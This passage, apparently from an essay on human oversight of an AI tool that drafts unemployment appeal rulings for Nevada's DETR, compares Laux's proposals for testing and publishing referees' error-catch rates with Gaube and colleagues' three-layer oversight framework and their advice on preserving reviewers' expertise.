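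| Limited powers | Several bodies with similar expertise check one another | It may move power away from the most competent body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can challenge a ruling because the oversight failed | They need to know how it failed |
| Transparency | DETR publishes its test results | Laypeople have to be able to understand them |

Laux expects all six to improve incentives but is less sure about their effect on competence. His rule of three differs from the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, because he thinks two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgments. His proposal is a theoretical argument that he doesn't test.

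His most useful demand is that institutions test their overseers and publish the results, with technical standards making disclosure mandatory. If DETR published the share of errors its overseers catch, with an uncertainty interval, the public would learn more than it does from the assurance that a human is involved in every decision. A rate of 20% would be embarrassing, but it could help legislators decide how many referees to pay for.

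Distrust could also discourage reviewers. Those in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to understand their role and how the AI worked, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues. Referees who feel under constant suspicion may do only what the auditors can measure. Laux's approach is less likely to have this effect if it also applies to managers, with DETR publishing the referees' caseloads along with their results.

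Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, offer a more practical framework. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into three layers. In Nevada, the referee would correct individual drafts, a technical team would look for patterns across many cases and change the tool, and compliance staff would enforce the law and the contract. A referee who finds that the tool keeps citing the wrong statute could then report the error to the technical team.

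They also developed a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two people were officially overseeing the same system and that responsibility might get lost between them. The template can help find gaps in a plan, but an agency can fill it in and still give its referees five minutes per draft.

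Gaube and colleagues also warn that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it, so institutions have to invest in maintaining that expertise. DETR could have its referees decide one appeal in ten without seeing a draft. If an appeal takes one hour with the tool and three without it, ten appeals would take twelve hours instead of ten. DETR could still have the tool draft a ruling for the tenth appeal, keep it hidden until the referee had finished, and then compare the two rulings.
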